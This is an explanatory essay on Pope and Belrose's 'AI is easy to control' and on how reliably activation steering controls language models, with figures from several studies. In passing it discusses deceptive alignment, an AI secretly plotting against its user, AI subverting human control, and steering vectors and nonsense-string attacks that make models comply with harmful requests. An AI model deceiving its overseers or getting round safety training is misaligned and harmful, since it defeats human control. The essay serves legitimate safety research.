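# Activation steering in Pope and Belrose's "AI is easy to control" and the objection that it is unreliable

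## What does "AI is easy to control" argue, and what part does activation steering play in it?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published the essay "AI is easy to control" in late 2023 on their website, AI Optimism. They think it very unlikely that humans will lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) and die out as a result, a common worry, and put the risk at about 1%. Their central reason is that developers can read and change everything that happens inside an AI system, while parents and teachers can only influence a child from outside. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their description of the risk as "a tail risk worth considering" and takes a much more pessimistic view.

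Pope and Belrose both had backgrounds in technical research. Belrose led interpretability work (the study of what the computations inside a network mean) at EleutherAI, an AI research group. Pope had won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy in September 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. His winning essay argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI suddenly becomes far more powerful and departs from human values in the process. Pope told the university that he and others who do not expect AI to doom humanity were preparing material to bring that view into public debate.

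Activation steering alters an AI model's internal state while it runs. Critics object that such changes are unreliable and narrow. This objection does limited damage to "AI is easy to control", because most of the essay's argument doesn't depend on steering.

### Weights, activations and gradient descent

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as a sentence, into numbers and pass those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights. The activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer for each new input.

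Developers train a network by gradient descent. They choose a measure of error, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much the error would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, currently 1, and the developer wants an output of 6 for an input of 2. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is 16, and the slope of the error with respect to the weight is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps move the weight towards 3 and the error towards zero. To do this, the developer needs to know the desired output but not what the weight represents.

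Activation steering would leave the weight at 1 and add to the activations, the numbers passing through the network. Braun (2026), a thesis on why steering sometimes fails, describes it as adding "a learned bias to the activations at inference time", meaning while the model is answering.

### The argument in steps

Pope and Belrose's case for easy control runs roughly like this:

1. Developers have white-box access to their models. They can read any weight or activation and change it. Nobody has comparable access to a living human brain.

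2. With that access, developers can calculate which changes to the weights will produce the behaviour they want. Pope and Belrose ask the reader to imagine the same access to a brain: optimisation algorithms could then "calculate the precise modifications to the synaptic weights" that would change how a person acts. Parents have no such tool, so they fall back on role models, rewards and punishments.

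3. Developers can also act on a model's processing directly. Pope and Belrose call this a cognitive intervention, and activation steering is one form of it.

4. Developers control what the model perceives. A language model's "sensory environment" is the text or images that somebody gives it.

5. Developers can repeat their experiments. They can run the model in many simulated settings, with and without a cognitive intervention, and reset its "memories" each time, so that it cannot adapt to being tested.

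Pope and Belrose argue that because AIs are easy to experiment on, research on controlling them will move faster than research on controlling people ever has. They also expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next.

Pope had made a similar distinction a little earlier, sorting methods of control into prompting, training and "runtime cognitive interventions". Prompting works through what a mind perceives, training works through what it learns, and a cognitive intervention changes its current thinking. Pope's human example of a cognitive intervention is getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable. Alcohol is a crude tool with many side effects, and whether steering is much less crude has to be measured.

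The passage on cognitive interventions that Byrnes quotes is mostly about testing. In it, Pope and Belrose write that developers can run many experiments "to find the most effective interventions" and then check that the model behaves as expected. This claim is about a search procedure, so it allows for interventions that fail, as long as tests reveal the failures before anyone relies on the method. The claim would be weakened if steering failed in ways that tests missed, or if developers found few interventions worth keeping.

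Byrnes doubts that the points about perception and repeatable experiments would hold for every kind of AI. He expects the most powerful future systems to be "brain-like", learning continually from their own experience and thought. A person can work out something new about string theory while lying in bed and staring into space, so controlling what a brain-like system sees would not control what it thinks. Experiments would also be less reliable, because a system whose weights change when it reads the morning newspaper is no longer quite the system that the developers tested. They could still restore a saved copy and run the test again, but they could not be sure that the result applies to the system now in use. For language models trained in the familiar way, Byrnes finds much of the essay's optimism "pretty plausible", although he finds the pessimistic accounts plausible as well.

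### The earlier version

Belrose had made the main argument on 16 September 2023 in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, her contribution to an online debate about pausing AI development. She argued that a moratorium would harm safety research by cutting it off from the most capable models. Researchers need to see a model misbehave, choose a correction and apply it, and she thought they were unusually well placed to do this with AI. She called her reason for thinking so "the white box argument" and believed that nobody had written it down before.

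Belrose wrote that developers have "full read-write access" to a network's internals. A network is a kind of computer program, and people can analyse and manipulate programs "however we want at essentially no cost". People have no such access to brains. Scans of electrical activity or blood flow give only a coarse picture, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. In a footnote, Belrose added that scientists had only recently mapped all the connections in a fruit fly's brain.

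"AI is easy to control" discusses one method in detail, gradient descent, and calls it "almost impossible to trick" because everything the network computes enters into the calculation of the gradient. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its user, the essay argues, gradient descent would "almost surely" make the plan less likely, since it favours simple solutions and the plan would not improve the AI's feedback. As support, the essay cites the reward systems of animals, which are a crude white-box method because they change neural circuits directly. In humans, the reward system reliably produces empathy for friends and a parental instinct. Developers play the role of the reward system in this analogy. The whole argument concerns training and does not depend on editing activations.

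"AI is easy to control" reuses much of the earlier text, including the passage about raising children, but it explains the murder-plot example by competition for the network's resources instead of by simplicity. In the wording that Byrnes quotes, gradient descent removes the plot because it can rebuild the circuitry behind it into circuits that "directly improve performance". Byrnes answers that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He suspects that this is because the brain's way of editing desires is much cruder than gradient descent. If so, the example counts against the argument as applied to brain-like AI, but not as applied to language models.

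In the sharpest reply to the September post, a reader objected to the phrase "at essentially no cost". The reader compared the situation to walking past a dumpster without knowing that it holds a suitcase full of millions of dollars. In one sense the money is free to take, but you won't take it, because all the value lies in knowing where to look. On this view, a trained network is a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and researchers spend months working out what small pieces of it do.

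Belrose replied that the step that took few resources was running a gradient-based optimiser, and that this was enough for "good-enough alignment". Interpretability was "icing on the cake" that would let developers steer models more effectively than they already could. The critic answered that most software engineers would call a terabyte of compiled code closer to a black box, even though they could inspect every bit. Belrose agreed that such code would take a lot of work to reshape, but said that a network with a trillion weights was different because she could retrain it to do many things. The critic was happy to call the network a black box with an extra output that reports the gradient, but not a white box, since being easy to reshape is little evidence that anyone understands it well.

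Belrose's defence against the suitcase comparison holds for training, because gradient descent finds useful changes without anyone knowing where to look. The comparison is a stronger objection to steering, because someone has to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the behaviour they want to change, and having access to the activations is not enough to find it.

### The dispute over "white box"

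The same disagreement returned when the joint essay appeared. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about AI safety, skimmed the essay and replied in Soares (2023), *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He agreed that having a model's weights is a reason for hope. But he saw a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside the model, and he thought interpretability research was too slow to close it.

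Pope, speaking only for himself, replied under Soares's post that Soares had misread the argument. Pope said he was arguing that white-box optimisation controls systems better than black-box optimisation does, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He added that whoever runs the optimiser need not understand the system's inner workings at all.

Pope's reply is right about training, since the one-weight example above needed no theory of the weight. But the reply also narrows the claim. Readers who take "white box" to mean that developers can see what a model is thinking will find the essay more reassuring than Pope's version of the argument justifies. The reply is also a weaker defence of cognitive interventions than of training. A developer can steer a model without a complete account of how it works, but needs some evidence that the change has the intended effect and doesn't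 affect other things.

Soares had a separate worry about cognitive interventions. He agreed that they would help people learn to align AI, but expected them to help people build more capable AI too, perhaps sooner. People would use these tools to develop their first theory of artificial minds, and the crucial test of that theory would come when a system first had a chance to subvert human control. First theories tend to fail in new conditions, as even Newton's mechanics did at high energies. This objection would hold even if steering worked very well on current models.

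Byrnes, who had argued with Belrose about the vocabulary a couple of months earlier, proposed that everyone stop using "white box" and "black box" because different fields use the terms differently. He suggested stating two facts instead. First, if a language model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't output "banana", whereas aircraft designers could probably explain far sooner why their plane pitches left in thin air. Second, anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on the weights, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. He thought neither fact by itself should make anyone an optimist or a pessimist.

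This is a better starting point than the disputed word, and people on both sides could accept it. In a comment under Byrnes's reply, the researcher Sam Marks listed white-box access among the real advantages that developers have over anyone trying to shape a human being. The two sides still disagree about what that access lets developers do.

### Which behaviour is the "desired" one?

Pope and Belrose describe calculating the changes that would cause "a desired change in behavior". One commenter objected that the difficulty lies in the word "desired". Gradient descent needs a measure of error, which developers build from examples or ratings. Many patterns of behaviour can fit the same training data, and developers want only some of them.

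When a model is rewarded for answers that human raters approve of, an honest model and one that gives the answers raters like to hear will both score well, as long as the raters cannot tell the difference. Because their scores on the training examples are the same, the gradient carries no information about which of the two the developers wanted, and even an exactly calculated gradient can train the wrong behavior. Belrose's own description makes the result depend on the chosen criterion, since backpropagation finds the best direction for improvement "on any criterion we specify".

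Pope argued in the exchange with Soares that networks easily learn human values and connect them to their decisions, so an AI would become aligned before it became dangerous. If that is true, the ambiguity in the training data matters less, because the pattern that gradient descent finds first will tend to be the right one. But this claim about how networks learn needs evidence beyond white-box access. Steering has the same problem of ambiguity on a smaller scale, because a developer usually computes a steering vector from examples chosen to show a particular behaviour, and those examples may also show something else.

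### How much rests on steering

"AI is easy to control" bases its argument mainly on training. The September version of the argument relied on gradient descent and reward. When challenged, Pope defended white-box optimisation, and Belrose thought a gradient-based optimiser was sufficient, with interpretability as an extra. If every steering vector failed, developers could still train their models, choose their inputs and repeat their experiments. Refuting the essay's case for training requires a direct objection to it, such as the one about specifying desired behaviour.

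Poor results for steering would still weaken Pope and Belrose's argument. They present cognitive interventions as a form of control that people lack over one another, and that control is less useful if the interventions often fail. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, they also call upbringing unreliable because there is "no guarantee that an intervention intended to change behavior" will change it in the intended direction. Braun reports that the effects of steering vectors vary from one sample to the next and are unreliable for many behaviours. Where a vector pushes some answers the wrong way, steering fails to meet the standard that Pope and Belrose apply to upbringing.

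## How does activation steering work, and what had it shown by the end of 2023?

Activation steering uses the differences in a language model's activations between one kind of text and another. A developer measures how the activations differ between two kinds of text, such as honest and dishonest answers, and then adds that difference to the activations while the model processes other text.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer of the model uses these lists to compute results, then adds the results to the lists. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, each list has 1,600 numbers. Such a list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in space. The difference between two lists is then an arrow from one point to the other.

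### The procedure

1. The developer writes prompts that show a behaviour, and matching prompts that show its absence or its opposite.

2. The model processes all the prompts, and the developer records the activations at one layer.

3. The developer averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is the steering vector, v.

4. While the model answers a new prompt, software replaces each activation vector h at that layer with h + αv. The remaining layers then run as usual on the changed numbers. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour.

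Some versions use only one pair of prompts, but any single pair differs in ways unrelated to the behaviour, and averaging over many pairs tends to cancel these differences out. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) instead subtracts the average activation over a sample of training text, so it needs no examples of the opposite behaviour.

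Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the prompts that show a behaviour have average activations of (3, 1), and the others have an average of (1, 1). Subtracting gives v = (2, 0). A new prompt then produces h = (0, 2), and the developer sets α to 1.5:

h + αv = (0, 2) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 2)

Suppose also that a later layer computes a score for the behaviour by multiplying the first number by 1 and the second by −0.5, then adding the results. Steering raises this score from −1 to 2. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts scores into probabilities, so the probability of the behaviour rises from about 27% to 88%.

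Other parts of the network use the same activations. If one of them multiplies the first number by −1 and the second by 1, steering lowers its score from 2 to −1, and the probability of whatever it controls drops from 88% to 27%. A developer who measured only the intended behaviour would miss this drop.

The calculation doesn't determine the best layer or strength, so developers try many combinations and keep what works. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) usually searched layers 6 to 24 of GPT-2-XL's 48 and strengths from 3 to 20. A vector for love worked best at layer 6, and a more abstract one for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. Too little strength has no visible effect, and too much ruins the text. At a strength of 100, one wedding vector produced broken sentences that kept repeating the word "wedding".

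### Concepts as directions

Adding the same vector to every activation makes sense only if a concept corresponds to roughly the same direction whatever the text is about. Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the classic example that the difference between the vectors for "men" and "women" is about the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". One activation vector can extend along thousands of directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the Matterhorn, using separate directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramids and peaks.

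A direction can reveal that a concept is present without influencing the output, so steering needs a stronger condition. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes that condition in its definition, requiring that moving an activation along a concept's direction make the concept more probable.

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that there is no accepted theory of how language models organise meaning, and cites evidence that they represent weekdays and months as points on circles. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can represent "one day later".

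### Weddings and anger in GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues published their method in August 2023. They built each vector from a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the model's activations for the prompt "I hate you because", the model continued with "you are so beautiful" instead of an insult.

Their clearest measurement was of a vector meant to steer the model toward talking about weddings. They generated 200 completions of "I went up to my friend and said" for each layer at which they could add the vector. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering.

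Turner and colleagues also looked for side effects. The wedding vector barely changed the model's accuracy on almost 30,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences about general knowledge. They then compared steering with putting the word "weddings" in front of the text, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next. On wedding-related text, steering lowered perplexity by 12.5% and the added word lowered it by 11%. On unrelated text, steering left perplexity almost unchanged, while the added word raised it by 13%. This suggests that steering isn't just equivalent to adding a prompt, although a single word is a weak example of prompting.

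For the most striking examples, the researchers revised their prompt pairs until they worked and printed the most compelling of three completions. They also printed failures, such as a "Love" vector that left the model as insulting as before when "Hate" was not subtracted, and a vector that was meant to make the model shout after the word "goose" but produced nonsense. They could not test the effect on reasoning because GPT-2-XL was too weak to reason well, and they did not know when strong steering would damage a model's abilities.

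### Truthful answers

Two months earlier, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) had used steering to make models more truthful. The paper tested LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, and two versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

They steered attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information from one token to another. For each head, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's activations. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and pushed each one's activations in the direction that leads from the average for false answers to the average for true answers.

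A model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment", and stronger steering produced more such replies. The main score therefore combined truthfulness with informativeness. Steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, one of the fine-tuned models.

Steering did better than fine-tuning but worse than few-shot prompting, which places worked examples before the question. Li and colleagues gave each method 5% of the questions to learn from and tested it on LLaMA-7B, which scored 30.5% with no help. Fine-tuning raised the score to 36.1%, steering to 43.5%, and few-shot prompting to 49.5%. Steering and few-shot prompting together raised it to 51.4%. When the model had to rank given answers instead of writing its own, steering raised accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%.

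Without further tuning, the vectors also raised accuracy somewhat on other tests, from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions that people had typed into Google, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on a broad exam of academic subjects. Li and colleagues left open whether the method would work in realistic conversations. They also stressed that their data covered only the avoidance of common misconceptions, which is one aspect of truth, and that the method alone was not "anywhere near sufficient" to ensure truthful answers.

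### Honesty, mood and refusal

In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied similar methods to a much wider range of concepts, including honesty, emotion, power-seeking and bias. They tested several ways of making LLaMA-2-Chat more honest, using the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA:

| Method | Accuracy, 7 billion weights | Accuracy, 13 billion weights |
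|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Fixed vector, variant of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed vector, from many examples | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| New vector for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Small trained add-on to the weights | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The fixed vectors improved results by 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points. The large gains came from two other methods. One computed a new vector for each input, which took more than three times as much computation, and the other trained an add-on, which is closer to fine-tuning. Zou and colleagues wrote that the likely weakness of a fixed vector is that it pushes in the same direction whatever the input is.

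Their experiments on harmful requests show that a vector can have strong effects, including on behavior other than the one it targets. The larger LLaMA-2-Chat model refused all of 500 harmful requests, but complied with all of them after the researchers added a vector for happiness. A vector for sadness made no difference. They also used steering to strengthen refusals in Vicuna-13B. When an attacker appended a string of nonsense characters that defeats safety training, Vicuna refused only 16% of harmful requests, and a fixed vector raised this to 81%. Without an attack, however, the same vector reduced the share of harmless requests that Vicuna fulfilled from 94% to 86% and did not improve its handling of harmful ones.

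Zou and colleagues also found that the best direction for detecting a concept may be useless for controlling it. One statistical method found the direction that best predicted which of two scenarios was happier, but adding that direction hardly changed what the model wrote.

They saw their work as progress against deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share human goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. They derived their honesty vectors by telling models to be honest or dishonest, and none of the experiments involved a model that was hiding its own goals. They acknowledged a related problem with their detector for immoral behaviour, which responded to the words "use the gun" even when the model said it would not use the gun. The detector may therefore not reliably track intent.

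### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the model's input, and the effect lasts as long as the text stays in the conversation. It takes few resources and anyone can do it, but long instructions use up some of the model's limited space for text. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the effect lasts until someone retrains the model or restores an earlier copy. It requires examples and enough computing power for gradient descent.

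Steering lasts only while the software adds the vector to the activations. A developer can adjust its strength continuously, which is impossible with a word in a prompt. Finding a vector requires running the model but not training it, and Turner and colleagues note that training a frontier model takes millions of times more computation than running it. Steering requires access to the activations, so customers of a company that keeps its model private cannot use it. Finding a good prompt pair, layer and strength also takes time, and Turner and colleagues concede that this makes their method less convenient than ordinary prompting.

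Activation steering can sometimes be made a permanent part of a model's weights, which makes it similar to fine-tuning. Li and colleagues point out that the constant their method adds at each layer is the same every time the model runs, so a developer can build it into the weights. The model then runs at its normal speed. The remaining difference from fine-tuning is that the developer finds the change by comparing average activations instead of by gradient descent.

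### Can developers edit an AI's thinking?

It was reasonable to find these results exciting, because steering shows that changing a model's activations changes its behaviour, while a probe shows only that the two go together. Random changes had little effect. When Li and colleagues pushed LLaMA-7B in a random direction, its score moved only from 30.5% to 31.2%. They also found that a probe could identify the right answer about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave it, which suggests that the model contained information it wasn't using. Turner and colleagues speculated that steering alters a model's currently active goals, and Zou and colleagues described their aim as reading and controlling an AI's "mind". Pope and Belrose's term "cognitive intervention" similarly describes steering as acting on a model's thinking.

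But a change in output doesn't show that anyone has edited a particular thought. Turner and colleagues used an anger vector nearly ten times as large as the activations they added it to, and estimated that about 90% of the result came from the vector and 10% from the prompt. That is closer to replacing the model's processing of the prompt than to correcting it. A vector can also carry more than its name suggests. If adding "happiness" makes a model help with crimes, the vector may carry a general willingness to please as well as a mood, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

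In the 2023 experiments, which mostly used models with 13 billion weights or fewer, researchers found directions that made certain kinds of output more common on average, often with small side effects on the tests they ran. These results are enough to make steering a candidate for the trial-and-error search that Pope and Belrose describe. But they are weak evidence about any single answer, since an average can rise while some answers get worse.

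## How reliably and how broadly does steering work when it is measured?

Suppose a developer steers a model on ten inputs and measures how far each output moves towards the intended behaviour. If seven move by +2 and three by −1, the average of +1.1 looks like success, even though 30% of the outputs moved the wrong way.

A fixed vector can have opposite effects because the rest of the network responds differently to each input. Let f(h) be the model's score for the intended behaviour when the activations at the steered layer are h. The gradient of f at h, written ∇f(h), lists how fast the score rises as each number in h increases. For a small strength α,

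f(h + αv) − f(h) ≈ α ∇f(h) · v

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Take v = (2, 0) and, to keep the numbers simple, α = 1. At an input where the gradient is (1, −0.5), the score changes by +2. At an input where the gradient is (−0.5, 1), the same vector changes it by −1. The vector pushes the wrong way wherever this product is negative.

If everything after the steered layer were linear, the gradient would be the same for every input and the vector would shift every score equally. Real networks have many nonlinear steps, so the gradient depends on h. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that such functions are approximately linear over a short enough distance. Success on inputs like those used to build a vector is therefore weak evidence that the concept has the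 same direction everywhere. The linear approximation also gets worse as α grows, so a vector that helps at low strength can do harm at high strength.

### How often vectors push the wrong way

Tan and colleagues were the first to study this variation input by input. They applied Panickssery and colleagues' method, which averages over many pairs of prompts, to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Their 40 sets of multiple-choice questions covered behaviours such as flattering the user, accepting correction and preferring immediate rewards. For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour, subtracted its score for the other answer, and repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. If the difference fell as the strength rose, the vector was steering the model away from the behaviour on that question. For several behaviours, this happened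 on almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from trivial biases towards particular answers. The researchers had balanced the training examples so that the matching answer was equally often A and B, but the vector for accepting correction still worked better when the matching answer was B, and others worked better when it was A. Many vectors also worked better towards "Yes" than towards "No". These biases explained much of the variation for some behaviours and little of it for others.

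Braun ran a similar test on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 of the behaviours and seven styles of training prompt, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 new ones to test it. Depending on the prompt style, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on 29% to 43% of all test questions. For individual behaviours the share ranged from 3% to 50%. Even on the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, it was between 9.5% and 22.5%.

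Steering can move the scores the wrong way without changing the model's answer. If the difference between the two scores falls from 3 to 2, the probability of the intended answer drops from about 95% to 88%, and the model will usually still choose it. Neither study's percentages show how many answers changed. They still matter to a developer who wants steering to make a model safer, because a vector that pushes a third of cases towards the unwanted behaviour will change the answer in some of the close ones.

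### Predicting which vectors will fail

The training examples partly indicate how reliably a vector will steer, because the vector averages differences in activations that may agree or conflict. If two pairs of prompts give differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), which points in roughly the same direction as both. If they give (0.5, 3) and (0.5, −3), most of each difference cancels out, and the average, (0.5, 0), points in a very different direction from either. Braun found that vectors had larger effects and fewer reversals when the differences agreed, and also when the behaviour's positive and negative examples formed separate clusters along the steering direction.

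Braun added instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, but this did not make steering reliable. The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions, some almost at right angles to each other, but they were about equally effective on average and tended to fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that the main problem is how the model represents the behaviour, because a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly. Tan and colleagues' results fit this view, since behaviours that were hard to steer in one of their two models were usually hard to steer in the other (a correlation of 0.77). However, all seven of Braun's prompt styles used the same underlying questions, so badly written questions could produce the same pattern.

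Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, offers a test closer to the gradient explanation. The last step of a language model turns its final activations into a score for every next word. Billa applied this step to the activations at earlier layers and counted how often the right word already had the highest score. Across 24 concepts with two answers each, this count predicted how strongly a vector could steer the model, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Steering towards a chosen continent raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points in Llama-8B, while steering on concepts involving odd and even numbers usually changed it by less than one point. Billa's explanation is that steering works when the added direction, passed through the last step on its own, favours the intended word.

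Some failures came from steering at the wrong layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, steering factual answers at the middle layers had no effect, but steering at later layers worked. A small neural network could recover most of the right answers from the middle-layer activations, so the information was there, but in a form that the model's last step couldn't use. A developer could run Billa's test before building any vectors, which would make the search for effective interventions that Pope and Belrose describe much quicker. But the test covers only one-word answers, and it failed to predict differences between five kinds of more varied task. It also predicts only which concepts will respond to steering, not which inputs will go wrong.

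### New prompts and other models

Tan and colleagues tested whether steering vectors still work when the surrounding text changes. They built vectors from ordinary prompts, then tried them on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts mostly worked on the changed ones too, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although the effects were weaker on average. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem for developers, who often want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

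Many of the 40 behaviours barely responded to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been poor, that the model may not represent these behaviours as directions, or that one label may cover several behaviours that the model treats separately.

Results can also fail to carry over from one model to another, so success on one or two models is weak evidence that a method works on others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, compares the model's word probabilities at its last layer with those at an earlier layer to favour factual answers. Its inventors had reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models, using one version of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Accuracy rose for two models,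 stayed the same for five and fell for three. The other two methods compress examples of a task, such as naming opposites, into a vector, and their success varied widely between model families. None of the three is the averaging method that Tan and Braun tested, so these results don't measure how reliable that method is.

### Multiple-choice tests and written answers

Most of these measurements use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to score. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) showed that this format can make a method look more effective than it is. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more willing to accept changes to its programming and asked whether it would authorise a more formal tone. It authorised the change when given options A and B, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone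 "without proper authorization".

Pres and colleagues argue that tests of steering should use open-ended answers, take the model's probabilities into account, allow comparison between behaviours, and compare the steered model with the unsteered one. They tested three behaviours with 50 open-ended prompts each, measuring how steering changed the likelihood of prepared answers that did or did not show the behaviour. Inference-Time Intervention, which Li and colleagues had used for truthfulness, made true answers more likely and false ones less likely. A vector for preferring immediate rewards made both kinds of answer less likely, which was not the intended effect. The vector for accepting correction had erratic effects.

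Judging steering only by the text a model produces can also make it look less effective than it is. In one example, Pres and colleagues asked a model steered towards immediate rewards whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The model chose to wait. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words, but steering had made it as likely as "latter", at 39% each, so another run could easily have gone the other way.

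These tests were small, and GPT-4 wrote the prepared answers, which may differ from what Llama would write. They are still a good reason not to assume a vector that works on multiple-choice questions will also work in conversation.

### Side effects

Stronger steering damages other abilities. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) increased the strength of several kinds of steering, and with every method the model's answers followed the user's instructions less and less well. Stronger steering in the later layers generally made the intended concept more prominent. In the earlier layers, the concept became more prominent at first and then faded, so very strong steering there weakened both the concept and the model's instruction-following.

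Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers and found that the loss of general ability was usually small. They also report that steering a model away from harmful content can make it less helpful, and steering it to be more aware of gender can increase its bias about age. One explanation is that concepts that often occur together in the training examples end up in the same vector. Another is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The directions for these concepts cannot all be at right angles, so moving along one also moves the activations along others.

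Using several vectors at once makes each of them less effective and reduces the model's general ability more than using one does. For small strengths, the gradient formula shows how one vector can weaken another's effect. With the gradient of (1, −0.5) from the earlier example, the vector (2, 0) raises the score for the first behaviour by 2. If the developer adds a second vector, (0, 2), for some other purpose, it lowers that score by 1 and cancels half of the effect. Vectors at right angles, like these two, can still interfere because each vector's effect depends on the gradient and not on the other vector. However, Wehner and colleagues report that enforcing right angles, and applying each vector to only some of the tokens, has reduced interference in practice.

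### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench is the most thorough of these comparisons. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The model had to answer ordinary requests while working a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its reply. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether the concept was present, how well the reply answered the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

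| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a small trained add-on to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Vector from average differences | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer the model, and the standard steering vector did badly. The same kind of vector was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so it carried the right information but gave poor control.

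AxBench counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, although LoReFT edits activations. LoReFT's score suggests that steering's weakness comes less from editing activations than from finding the edit by subtracting averages. But gradient descent is not enough by itself, because another vector trained that way scored only 0.026 in the same comparison.

The last row of the table refers to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, each with its own direction. Researchers label each feature with the concept it seems to represent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that poor labels had caused the low score, so they relabelled the features of the larger Gemma model by matching them to the tags people had put on online forum posts. With the new labels, steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but still trailed prompting. They also found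 that the language model acting as judge sometimes gave a zero for the concept to replies that were plainly about it. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful in research than in products.

The survey by Wehner and colleagues seems more favourable to steering. In the papers they reviewed, editing a model's internal representations controlled behaviour better than prompting in 18 comparisons and worse in 7. Against fine-tuning, it did better in 18, equally well in 3 and worse in 5. The survey covers a wider range of methods, including trained edits similar to LoReFT and some methods that change the weights. Wehner and colleagues also warn that most of the comparisons come from papers promoting the edits, which biases the count in favour of editing. AxBench deserves more weight on the narrow question it tests, whether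 simple vectors can bring a topic into a reply as well as a prompt can. All four papers in the survey that combined edits with prompting, fine-tuning or a change to how the model picks words found that the combination worked better than either method alone, which may be the survey's most useful finding for developers.

### Vectors trained on one example

A comparison with prompting assumes that the model follows the prompt. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that steering matters most when this assumption fails, as it might with a deceptive model. The article accepts that prompting takes little effort and often works well, and it cites a report that trained vectors did no better than prompting at making Google's Gemini 1.5 more truthful. But telling a deceptive model to be honest may have no effect. Developers may also be unable to collect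 contrasting examples, because they don't know which inputs bring out the bad behaviour.

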